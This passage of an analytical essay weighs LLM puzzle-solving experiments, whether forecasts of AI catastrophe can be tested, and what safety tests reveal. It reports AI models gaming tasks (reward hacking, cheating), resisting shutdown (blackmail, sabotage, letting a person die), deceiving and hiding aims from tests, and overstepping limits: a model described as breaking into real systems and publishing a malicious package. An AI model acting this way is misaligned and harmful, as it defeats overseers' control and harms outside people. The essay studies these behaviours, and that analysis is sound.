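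1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million votes. A million-move solution would then be perfect about 99% of the time.

Removing the history probably mattered. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that doing so made non-reasoning models less prone to further errors after seeing their own earlier ones. The voting works only if the right move is the most common choice. With *p* = 0.4, voting would cut the chance of a right move to 16%.

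*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, found that this happens in Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé gave models a good strategy and asked for one move at a time. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. When it made a mistake, it had usually chosen a legal move but copied the new board incorrectly, for example by leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour.

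Pushkin and Abbé overcame many of these errors by having the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current and the previous position, and taking a vote when its answers differed. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour 76% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 of each, which take 323 moves, 80% of the time. The models in Apple's experiments had failed at Checkers Jumping with four checkers of each colour, but they had to write the whole solution in one answer.

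Some newer models still show the original collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus on nine puzzles, and again reported a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grew. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so we can't tell from these results where the strongest would fail.

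### How each explanation fared

| Explanation for the low scores | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The models ran out of room to answer | They should succeed if asked for a few moves at a time | Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about eight disks |
| The models gave up on long answers | Their answers should show it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this from nine disks, but the collapse began earlier |
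| Some crossings were impossible | Models should do better on solvable ones | Gemini solved up to 100 pairs, but Apple's models had failed with three |
| Models had seen too few large crossings | They should fail at large crossings | Gemini solved them with a boat for four |
| The models lost track of the position | They should succeed if shown it | Two models did worse |
| Small errors added up | Correcting each move should allow much longer solutions | This worked for Tower of Hanoi, but voting alone was not enough for Checkers Jumping |
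| The models knew the method | They should be able to write a program | Several did for 15 disks, in a small number of trials |

### Does writing the program count as reasoning?

Nobody seriously disputes that models can write a program for Tower of Hanoi. Chan thinks this shows that the models understand the puzzle. He says that he too would almost certainly make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and would write a program instead. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is probably in the training data. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method.

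Part of this disagreement is testable. If models only recall a published program, they should fail when a rule change stops the usual program from working, such as a ban on moves directly between the first and third pegs. That variant is well known, so a good test would use several new rules. Marcus makes a similar question harder to settle by saying that larger models sometimes improve because they were trained on the specific problem, and that outsiders can never know when this has happened. Outsiders can get evidence by testing the models on unpublished puzzles.

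The rest of the dispute depends on what people mean by "reasoning". If it means carrying out a long procedure without help, the models in Apple's experiment were bad at it, as most people would be. A correct program for a new puzzle is strong evidence of reasoning if the word means finding a method that works. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately left this question to philosophers, and the million correct moves in their experiment do not resolve it, because they had decided in advance how to divide the task.

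The dispute matters most if failure at these puzzles predicts failure elsewhere. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus argued that we would not "solve physics" with systems that cannot manage Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. A system that made a major discovery in physics but still failed at that puzzle would be strong evidence against his claim.

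## Can a forecast of AI catastrophe be tested before the event?

Researchers could repeat Apple's puzzle experiments with other prompts, models and tools, but they can't test a forecast that AI will kill everyone by repeating the event. Barnett and colleagues argue that such a forecast is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory has no such support. They say the theory most naturally predicts that we would keep catching today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do.

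Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its aims. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They argue that many motives would explain the cookies, and that murder is implausible without specific evidence of malice.

The comparison is persuasive because people have eaten cookies at the office countless times and poisonings are extremely rare. We have no such record for systems more capable than their overseers, and the two sides disagree about whether those systems would be as harmless as coworkers. S.K., who wrote a point-by-point reply to the essay, adds that no present model could survive without people or take over the world, so a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. If so, the absence of plots is about equally likely under both theories,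 but the pessimists then need other evidence for theirs.

Barnett made a more precise version of the charge in 2024, in an exchange about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of extinction this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development, while Barnett put it below 20%. He argued that anyone whose model of the world justifies confidence as high as theirs should be able to use it to make novel predictions about the years before the disaster. This is a fair demand on someone who claims to know how AI will turn out, but less fair on someone who gives disaster a 20% chance because nobody understands these systems well.

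Another participant pointed out that if events have made pessimists more confident, the opposite events should have made them less confident, so their theory must have been testable all along. One pessimist replied that he had become more confident partly because other people's hopes for alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) had visible flaws. He therefore predicted that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. That prediction could fail, but it doesn't distinguish his view from that of Barnett and colleagues, who credit the improvement in chatbots to patches rather than to any such theory.

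### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think they can foresee the outcome without foreseeing how it will come about. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes a passage where they distinguish "easy calls" from "hard calls". It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, but nobody can calculate where each molecule will end up. Similarly, a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. *Resources for Part II*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's extinction scenario "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways.

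They are right not to make the theory depend on the scenario. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has only an 11% chance of happening in full, even if its ending is very likely by one route or another.

But someone who knows that the ice cube will melt can also predict that after a minute it will be smaller and the water cooler. Climate scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast it for 2040 and 2070, though they cannot forecast the weather on a particular day in 2100. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to look for it next week. These predictions describe what the likely paths have in common, and it is reasonable to ask pessimists for similar predictions about AI.

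Some good forecasts lack intermediate signs. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute shows no sign of ageing, yet its chance of lasting an hour is 2^(−60), or less than one in a billion billion. A losing lottery ticket looks like a winning one until the draw. We trust these forecasts because people have observed many other atoms and lotteries. A forecaster who cannot offer intermediate signs therefore needs a rule that has worked in other cases.

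Pessimists often use chess as an analogy. You can predict that Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, will beat you, even though you can't predict its moves. Barnett objects that this assumes a contest with one winner, with all the AIs on one side and all of humanity on the other. The example does show why warning signs might be hard to see, since a beginner may think the game is even until just before checkmate. But we expect Stockfish to win because it has won so many games, and no superintelligence has such a record.

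Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on a rule drawn from evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people later invented contraception. The two writers expect AI systems to depart from their training in a similar way once they have new options. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every parameter. They think bringing up a child is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

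In the comments on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader objected that developers adjust all of a model's parameters using a simple measure of error, so their control is less precise than it sounds. This objection weakens the contrast with evolution but does not make evolution a reliable guide, because one species that invented contraception is far less evidence than thousands of lottery draws.

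### Only one critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people will have only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because developers can test their methods only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work once it is strong enough. If this is right, success with weak systems may be poor evidence of what happens later.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the divide will be so sharp. They point out that nobody could simply switch off Microsoft, yet Microsoft could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, during which people can notice problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow progress might not help, and compare AI to captive dragons that will roast their keepers once they mature, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether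 raising them slowly would make them safer.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is an example of a single try. Engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained sideways speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to handle, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Years of success on the old rocket had not shown that the software would be safe on the new one. But investigators concluded that the engineers could have found the fault before launch by testing the software on the ground with simulated data from the planned flight.

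Similarly, researchers can look for failures at smaller increases in capability. If the step to superintelligence is as dangerous as the pessimists think, methods that make one generation of models safe should often stop working on a much more capable generation. If the methods kept working through many large increases in capability, that would count against the pessimists but not refute them, because the last step could still be different. Researchers could also simulate the conditions of the last step, but a capable model might realise it was in a simulation.

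### Is unfalsifiability mutual?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI and is himself a pessimist, thinks critics misuse the word "unfalsifiable". He argues that it describes a relation between two theories that make the same predictions, at least until some date. Evidence from before that date can't favor either theory, so anyone who calls the rival theory unfalsifiable has to say the same of their own.

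Kokotajlo illustrates this with a cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. Suppose someone warns that the fire will spread and kill the dog. If the room gets hotter, that counts against anyone who said the fire would go out, but not against someone who expected the fire to spread and the dog to survive.

Some evidence suggests that disputes about AI are like this. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Opponents mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, such as whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely about current facts. The guests of one podcast may not be typical, and the study covers what they said rather than their private reasons.

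One of Kokotajlo's critics replied that falsifiability is not symmetric. Jesus's return tomorrow would refute the claim that he will never return, but a day without his return would not refute the claim that he eventually will. Kokotajlo answered that each uneventful day still counts slightly against the claim that Jesus will return. This is correct if that claim gives his return some chance of happening each day.

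The same applies to AI. Suppose a pessimist gives disaster a 10% chance in each year after someone builds a superintelligence, and an optimist gives it 0.1%. The chance of ten safe years is then 0.9^10, or 35%, by the pessimist's estimate and 99% by the optimist's, so ten safe years would favour the optimist by almost 3 to 1. A pessimist who doesn't state a yearly chance can keep saying that disaster is still to come, however many safe years pass. Safe years before anyone builds a superintelligence don't favour either forecast.

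The critic also compared the theory that the sky is green with the theory that it could be any colour. If the second theory gives each of ten colours an equal chance, a green sky favours the first theory by 10 to 1, because any other colour would have refuted it, while the second theory is compatible with all ten.

Both sides are therefore right about different things. Whether an observation can decide between two theories depends on what both predict, but how much a theory rules out depends on that theory alone. The claim that a superintelligence built by present methods will kill everyone rules out a great deal about what happens after someone builds one. Its implications for chatbots are less clear. If optimists thought friendly chatbots were more likely than pessimists did, the chatbots' friendliness is evidence for the optimists' view. Pessimists can avoid this conclusion by saying that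 they expected friendliness just as much, but then they have to explain why their theory made it so likely.

### Which of the pessimists' predictions came true?

Yudkowsky and Soares say where their theory differs from the optimists'. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another part of the book's supplement, they accept that an AI with strange drives would usually act as helpfully as one that deeply wants to help. They therefore direct readers to edge cases and list six, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on programming tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and not like what we would expect if AIs were easy to make nice.

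Barnett and colleagues reply that all six kinds of behaviour are distinctly human. But a theory of "human drives" rules out hardly any more behaviour, since people have done almost every harmful thing imaginable. The supplement also has stranger examples, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walling players of the video game Minecraft into a small box to "protect" them. Human drives also would not make a superintelligence safe, because a selfish person with unlimited power would be dangerous.

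The supplement also calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" and warns that lessons from them may not carry over to superintelligence. If so, the six failures are also weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably give failures more weight than good behaviour, because developers train models to behave well. But they cannot treat the failures as a guide to superintelligence while dismissing the good behaviour entirely.

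Predictions that pessimists made before the events are a better test. These are the main ones:

- **AI would become powerful and important.** MIRI said this when many people thought human-level AI was impossible or centuries away. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, predicted it too, so its success does not favour pessimism over optimism.
- **AI systems would exploit flaws in the goals people gave them.** They do, but another reader of the repost pointed out that researchers knew this before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a target and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. It was less obvious that much more capable systems would still do such things, and Claude's cheating supports pessimists who expected that.
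- **AI systems would try to avoid being switched off.** Steve Omohundro predicted this in 2008, on the grounds that a system can hardly achieve its goal if it is not running. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports tests of 16 models in simulated scenarios, in which some chose blackmail to prevent their shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time in one comparison.
- **A small group would create advanced AI by writing a program that improved itself.** Critics attribute this expectation to Yudkowsky's early work, along with a tendency to play down computing power. Large companies with enormous data centres built today's leading models instead. One defender estimates that clever methods still account for about half of the progress in recent decades, in which case Yudkowsky was partly right about their importance.

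The prediction about shutdown is the most impressive, because many people doubted that software would try to preserve itself. But Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now blames this behaviour mainly on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. If Anthropic is right, Omohundro predicted the behaviour correctly but for the wrong reason. Researchers could test this by training a model without such text. The behaviour should largely disappear if Anthropic's explanation is correct, whereas Omohundro's reasoning implies that a capable model with a goal would still resist shutdown.

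The old warnings about AI systems that, like a literal-minded genie, grant a wish in a way nobody wanted are harder to score. Critics say chatbots refute these warnings because they usually understand what people mean. Defenders reply that the worry was always that an AI would understand and not care. The supplement gives some evidence for this narrower worry, since some chatbots encourage a user's delusions in long conversations even though they will say that doing so is wrong. To show that this was always the worry, defenders would need to quote statements from before chatbots existed.

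*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that newcomers to the debate tend not to know about the negative aspects of Yudkowsky's forecasting record. That record is a good reason not to trust him merely because he was early, but his arguments could be sound even if his forecasts were poor. Pessimists can meet Barnett's demand for predictions. He exempted Kokotajlo from the charge of unfalsifiability because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions about the next several years.

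### Reassurances that forbid nothing

Optimists also make forecasts that no observation could contradict. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the speakers in Koçak and colleagues' study, argues that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist in the same study, replies that there is no second chance after extinction. LeCun's generalisation also sets no deadline, so a fix that comes after about a century of harm still fits it. Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, despite early warnings that lead was poisonous, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

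Barnett and colleagues claim more specifically that models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI found problems and patched them. Models could have failed to become more controllable, so the improvement is evidence for their approach. But the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that patches have not stopped jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its rules. People still find them, often within hours of a model's release. Optimists who say that developers will fix problems as they arise should say whether that includes jailbreaks, and by when they expect a solution.

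Another common reassurance is that people always fear new technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming would destroy civilisation, and ends the list with the fear of AI. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and still thinks his only error was the dates. It asks for the latest date by which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. This is a reasonable request, but his forecast depends on someone building a superintelligence. The time limit should therefore start when one is built, which has not happened yet.

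If people fear every new technology, their fear is little evidence of whether a particular one is dangerous. Humanity's record of survival is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. The record of lesser disasters doesn't have this bias, and it includes some warnings that were correct, such as those about asbestos.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, precautions may have prevented it, although others argue that there was never a danger. Before 2000, many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and governments and companies spent heavily to prevent failures when the date changed. Little went wrong, which is what we would expect whether the repairs worked or were unnecessary. A better test is to compare countries that made different efforts. Italy did much less than the United States and also had few problems, which suggests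 that some of the spending was unnecessary, although Italians also used software that others had repaired.

Dropping a precaution can also test whether it was needed. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November. No wave of misuse followed, which is better evidence that the model was fairly harmless than the absence of such a wave while it was withheld.

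These reassurances would be testable if the people offering them committed themselves to something like this:

| Reassurance | What it would have to forbid |
|---|---|
| "We will fix problems as they arise" | A named kind of serious flaw lasting through three more generations of models despite sustained effort, or irreversible harm before a fix arrives |
| "People always fear new technology" | A disaster above a stated size from a technology whose own leading developers had warned of one |
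| "Nothing happened, so there was no danger" | Serious harm where people took no precautions, or soon after they dropped them |

### Uncertain, therefore safe

A claim that nobody can test may still be true. Cosmologists expect that in about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have receded out of sight. Those galaxies would still exist, but astronomers living then could not test the claim that they do. Untestability also cannot count against both a claim and its denial. Nobody can now test the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone or, for the same reason, the claim that it would spare us.

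In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, that extinction through AI was, like every other future, "a distant possibility", and that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what to expect, but few people would conclude that it was safe.

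Alexander considers three ways to defend Cowen's conclusion. One is that inventions almost never wipe out humanity. Suppose there have been 100 major inventions and none has done so. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases, which gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. But Alexander says we could instead count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one. If the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, as he says, the same rule gives 13 in 14, or about 93%. That comparison is doubtful, because some of the earlier species may have evolved into the later ones. Still, the example shows that the estimate depends heavily on what we count, and Cowen had not argued for one choice over another.

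Another defence is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. Alexander replies that anyone could make extinction seem as unlikely as they liked by inventing more outcomes, such as aliens who bring gingerbread. He also rejects the idea that we should assign a danger zero probability until someone proves it is real. He recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

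Alexander's rule for total ignorance, to give a statement a probability of 50%, has a similar problem. Giving 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little" would add up to 150%. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify a high estimate of the risk any more than a low one. Alexander does not rely on ignorance for his own estimate, which was 33% at the time. He did not answer Cowen's fair point that it is easier to describe how something could be destroyed than how it could carry on, so people who argue about the future for a long time may talk themselves into pessimism.

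### Acting before anyone knows

People often have to decide what to do before they can test a forecast. S.K. argues that nobody should build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone, even if it would otherwise create a utopia. Barnett has put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10% to 20%, yet he opposes a global pause. He thinks AI could save many lives and greatly raise living standards. He also thinks a pause would barely reduce the risk and might increase it by concentrating power. People with similar estimates of the danger can still disagree about policy because they disagree about what a pause would achieve and how to weigh the benefits of AI.

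Critics sometimes compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as believers even if they are unsure God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. Applied generally, this reasoning would let anyone demand any sacrifice by inventing a large enough threat. It would also support the opposite demand, since someone else could invent an equally large threat that would result from obeying the first.

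The objection is a good one when the case for action depends entirely on how terrible the disaster would be. One test is whether the advocate would demand the same sacrifice if the probability were a million times smaller. Alexander's case does not depend on a tiny probability. He cites a survey in which the typical AI researcher put the risk at between 5% and 10%, and people routinely insure their houses against much less likely events.

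People can take a risk seriously by studying it before they resort to extreme measures. After scientists learned that an asteroid impact had probably killed the dinosaurs, governments paid astronomers to search for dangerous asteroids, and the search showed that the risk in the near future was small. Research on AI risk could be similarly useful. However, astronomers can predict an impact by tracking an asteroid's path, while researchers have not yet agreed on what to measure in an AI system to predict a catastrophe.

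### Confidence needs evidence in both directions

Untestable forecasts are most suspicious when people make them with great confidence. Someone who starts by giving catastrophe a 10% chance would need evidence favouring catastrophe by 891 to 1 to reach 99%, or evidence favouring safety by about 11,000 to 1 to reach 0.001%. In the discussion of the repost, one reader gave less than a 0.001% chance that a single person or AI would have more power than everyone else combined within ten years. He admitted that the figure was just a guess. Neither he nor someone who is nearly certain of disaster has any observations of superintelligence to rely on.

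Forecasts of AI catastrophe have to rely mainly on arguments. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. If disaster requires a bad answer to all three, and each bad answer is 80% likely given the others, the chance of disaster is about 51%. Soares has argued that there are many separate routes to disaster, which would make it more likely. Three independent routes, each with a 40% chance, would give a 78% chance of disaster. But the routes may not be independent, since one discovery about how to control AI could block several of them.

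The arguments may also be wrong. Suppose a pessimist's argument puts the risk of disaster at 99%, but the pessimist admits a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The pessimist's overall estimate should be 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 81%. An optimist whose argument puts the risk at 0.001%, and who admits a 10% chance of a flaw that would also make the risk 10%, should estimate about 1%, which is a thousand times the risk the argument implied.

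## What does behaviour in tests tell us about whether a model is safe?

Arguments about catastrophe would matter less if tests could show whether a model was safe, but both sides can dismiss results they don't like. If a model behaves well, a pessimist can say that it is hiding its aims. If it behaves badly, an optimist can say that it was playing a role, or that the testers provoked it or set up the test wrongly. Each explanation is sometimes right, and researchers have checked several of them.

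### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of an AI hiding its aims in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined developers who confine an AI, watch how it behaves, and release it only if it cooperates. An AI intelligent enough to know that the developers would reject its aims would cooperate too, because being released would help it achieve those aims. It would act on them openly only once it was too strong to stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He warned that if every improvement in AI had so far brought fewer accidents, people could become overconfident that the next one would too.

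Barnett and colleagues reply with their comparison to a coworker's homemade cookies, but their argument and Bostrom's are about different probabilities. Bostrom's is about how likely an AI with hidden aims is to behave well, and it shows that such an AI may behave almost as well as a safe one. The cookie comparison is about how likely an AI is to have hidden aims in the first place. Nobody would eat the cookies if one coworker in ten were a poisoner, so the analogy reassures us about AI only if we already have reason to think that training seldom produces hidden aims.

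### How much a good result is worth

Suppose that a safe model behaves well in 99% of tests, and that a model concealing its aims behaves well in 95%. A good result then favours safety by only 1.04 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.95), while a bad result favours concealment by 5 to 1 (0.05 ÷ 0.01). Someone who initially gave concealment a 10% chance would lower it to 9.6% after a good result and raise it to 36% after a bad one. If these figures are about right, pessimists can reasonably give one failure much more weight than one success.

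Good results are stronger evidence of safety when the tests are more likely to expose concealment. If the concealing model would slip in 40% of tests, it would pass five independent tests with probability 0.6^5, or about 8%. The safe model would pass all five with probability 0.99^5, or about 95%. Five passes would then be about 12 times as likely from the safe model, and the probability of concealment would fall from 10% to below 1%.

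But the tests may not be independent. Suppose the concealing model has a 50% chance of recognising all tests of this kind and never slipping, and otherwise slips in 80% of them. It still slips 40% of the time on average, but it now passes all five tests about half the time, so five passes favour safety by less than 2 to 1. As with failed prompts, varied tests are better evidence than similar ones.

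A pessimist might also argue that a concealing model would be more careful than a safe one and would therefore have the cleaner record. This is a coherent view, but anyone who holds it has to treat a lapse as a sign of safety:

| How often a concealing model behaves well | One good result favours | One bad result favours |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Safety, by 1.65 to 1 | Concealment, by 40 to 1 |
| 95% | Safety, by 1.04 to 1 | Concealment, by 5 to 1 |
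| 99.9% | Concealment, by 1.01 to 1 | Safety, by 10 to 1 |

A pessimist who counts a model's bad behaviour in tests as evidence of hidden aims must also count its good behaviour as evidence against them, though perhaps as very weak evidence.

These percentages are illustrations. Researchers can estimate real ones by training models to have hidden aims and counting how often a test catches them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relies partly on its experience with adversarially designed training to argue that its models are unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make passing a test weaker evidence of safety.

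### Role-play, confusion and provocation

Optimists' excuses for models' bad behaviour can also be tested. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known example. Researchers had reported that some models sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, even when the prompt told them to allow shutdown, and many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated and found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish the task. Their investigation could have refuted the optimists' excuse, but it largely supported it.

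Excuses of this kind are easy to invent, so researchers need to know how often a harmless model would produce the same result. Gupta and colleagues measured this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure programs, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless examples. Of its coherent answers, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. A rate of 6% after training on harmful examples is therefore not enough to show that the harm in the examples caused the misaligned answers.

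The measured rate of misalignment can depend as much on the scoring as on the model. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also tested detectors that look for deception in a model's internal activity, which often flagged the model when it was being sarcastic or translating someone else's lie.

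An optimist who blames role-play when a model fails a safety test must also discount the tests it passes. Suppose a scenario encourages villainy so strongly that a safe model would misbehave 50% of the time and a misaligned one 60% of the time. Misbehaviour is then only 1.2 times as likely from a misaligned model as from a safe one, and good behaviour is only 1.25 times as likely from a safe model as from a misaligned one. A model may also be playing a role when it behaves well. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares remark that acting friendly need not make a model kind, just as playing a sea captain doesn't make it one.

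### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares list six misbehaviours that they attribute to "alien drives", including some of the most disturbing test results so far. An early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and left itself secret notes. In a hypothetical scenario Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models chose to let a person die, or at least acted out that choice, to avoid being replaced or updated. Barnett and colleagues call all six behaviours human and add that they are rare. The list alone is not enough to show which reading is right.

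How often such behaviour is reported also depends on who looks for it. Yudkowsky and Soares think Claude features in so many published examples because Anthropic runs the relevant experiments, while other companies barely check. If so, the number of published examples isn't a reliable way to compare companies' models.

There are reasons to expect models to have human-like drives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them many human-like concepts, including honesty and helpfulness. Qureshi reports a guess by the researcher Owain Evans that models mostly act through personas, characters learned from text, rather than through a hidden alien agent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models switch between personas, but they argue in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors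 correlate?*, another part of the supplement, that what matters is the machinery that chooses which persona to present.

This disagreement suggests an experiment. If bad behaviour belongs to a persona, it should appear alongside that persona's other traits and disappear when the model adopts a different persona. For example, a model that cheats because it is playing a dishonest programmer should also be more willing to lie about its qualifications, and should stop cheating when it plays a scrupulous programmer. If the behaviour comes from the machinery underneath, it should persist whichever persona the model adopts, and it need not come with the traits that accompany it in people. Evans thinks reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score its work, may be this second kind of behaviour.

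Some chatbots encourage users' delusions despite saying that this is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a chatbot may in some sense forget what it knows during a long conversation, or that it may be pursuing something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction. Testers could remind the chatbot of the harm during such a conversation, which should help if forgetting is the problem.

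Some test results would count against the claim that models have alien drives. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discount the fact that some Claude models resist being made harmful, because a model that cared about a crude substitute for harmlessness would resist too. That is reasonable, but in some situations the crude substitute should favour a different choice from real harmlessness. If researchers kept testing models in unfamiliar situations of this kind, and the models kept choosing what people actually meant by harmlessness, the claim would become less plausible.

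Barnett and colleagues object to drawing conclusions from jailbreaks, because people choose those inputs to make a model misbehave, and a superintelligence might never encounter them. A fairer test would put a model under pressure in a situation that nobody had designed to make it misbehave.

### An accidental test

Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic was testing its models on hacking exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a partner's misconfigured environment gave them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its models then broke into real systems.

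The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of these systems leaked to enter a real security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. It first reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and described them as closer to operational failures. According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked this back. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*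 (2026), the company blamed both poor security and two alignment problems. By September it was calling the alignment problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and it admitted that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

The company had tested its original excuse, that Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it sincerely thought they were simulated. If that were true, the model should have been unable to recognise signs that the systems were real, or should have stopped when those signs became stronger. Researchers showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

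The researchers also reran the model from points in the original record, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. With this evidence, when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

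Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it had just read a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This looks more like a loss of control over a long task than a settled plan, and it suggests that reminders might only briefly keep chatbots from encouraging delusions.

The optimists had better evidence from a different model, built for internal research, which attacked outside systems after the target of its exercise shut down. When the researchers reran the exercise with instructions that let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of finding that the target had gone. Part of the problem was therefore that the original exercise gave the model no acceptable way to stop.

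Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident, which occurred during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so misconfiguration cannot explain the incident.

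### What each camp can take from the incidents

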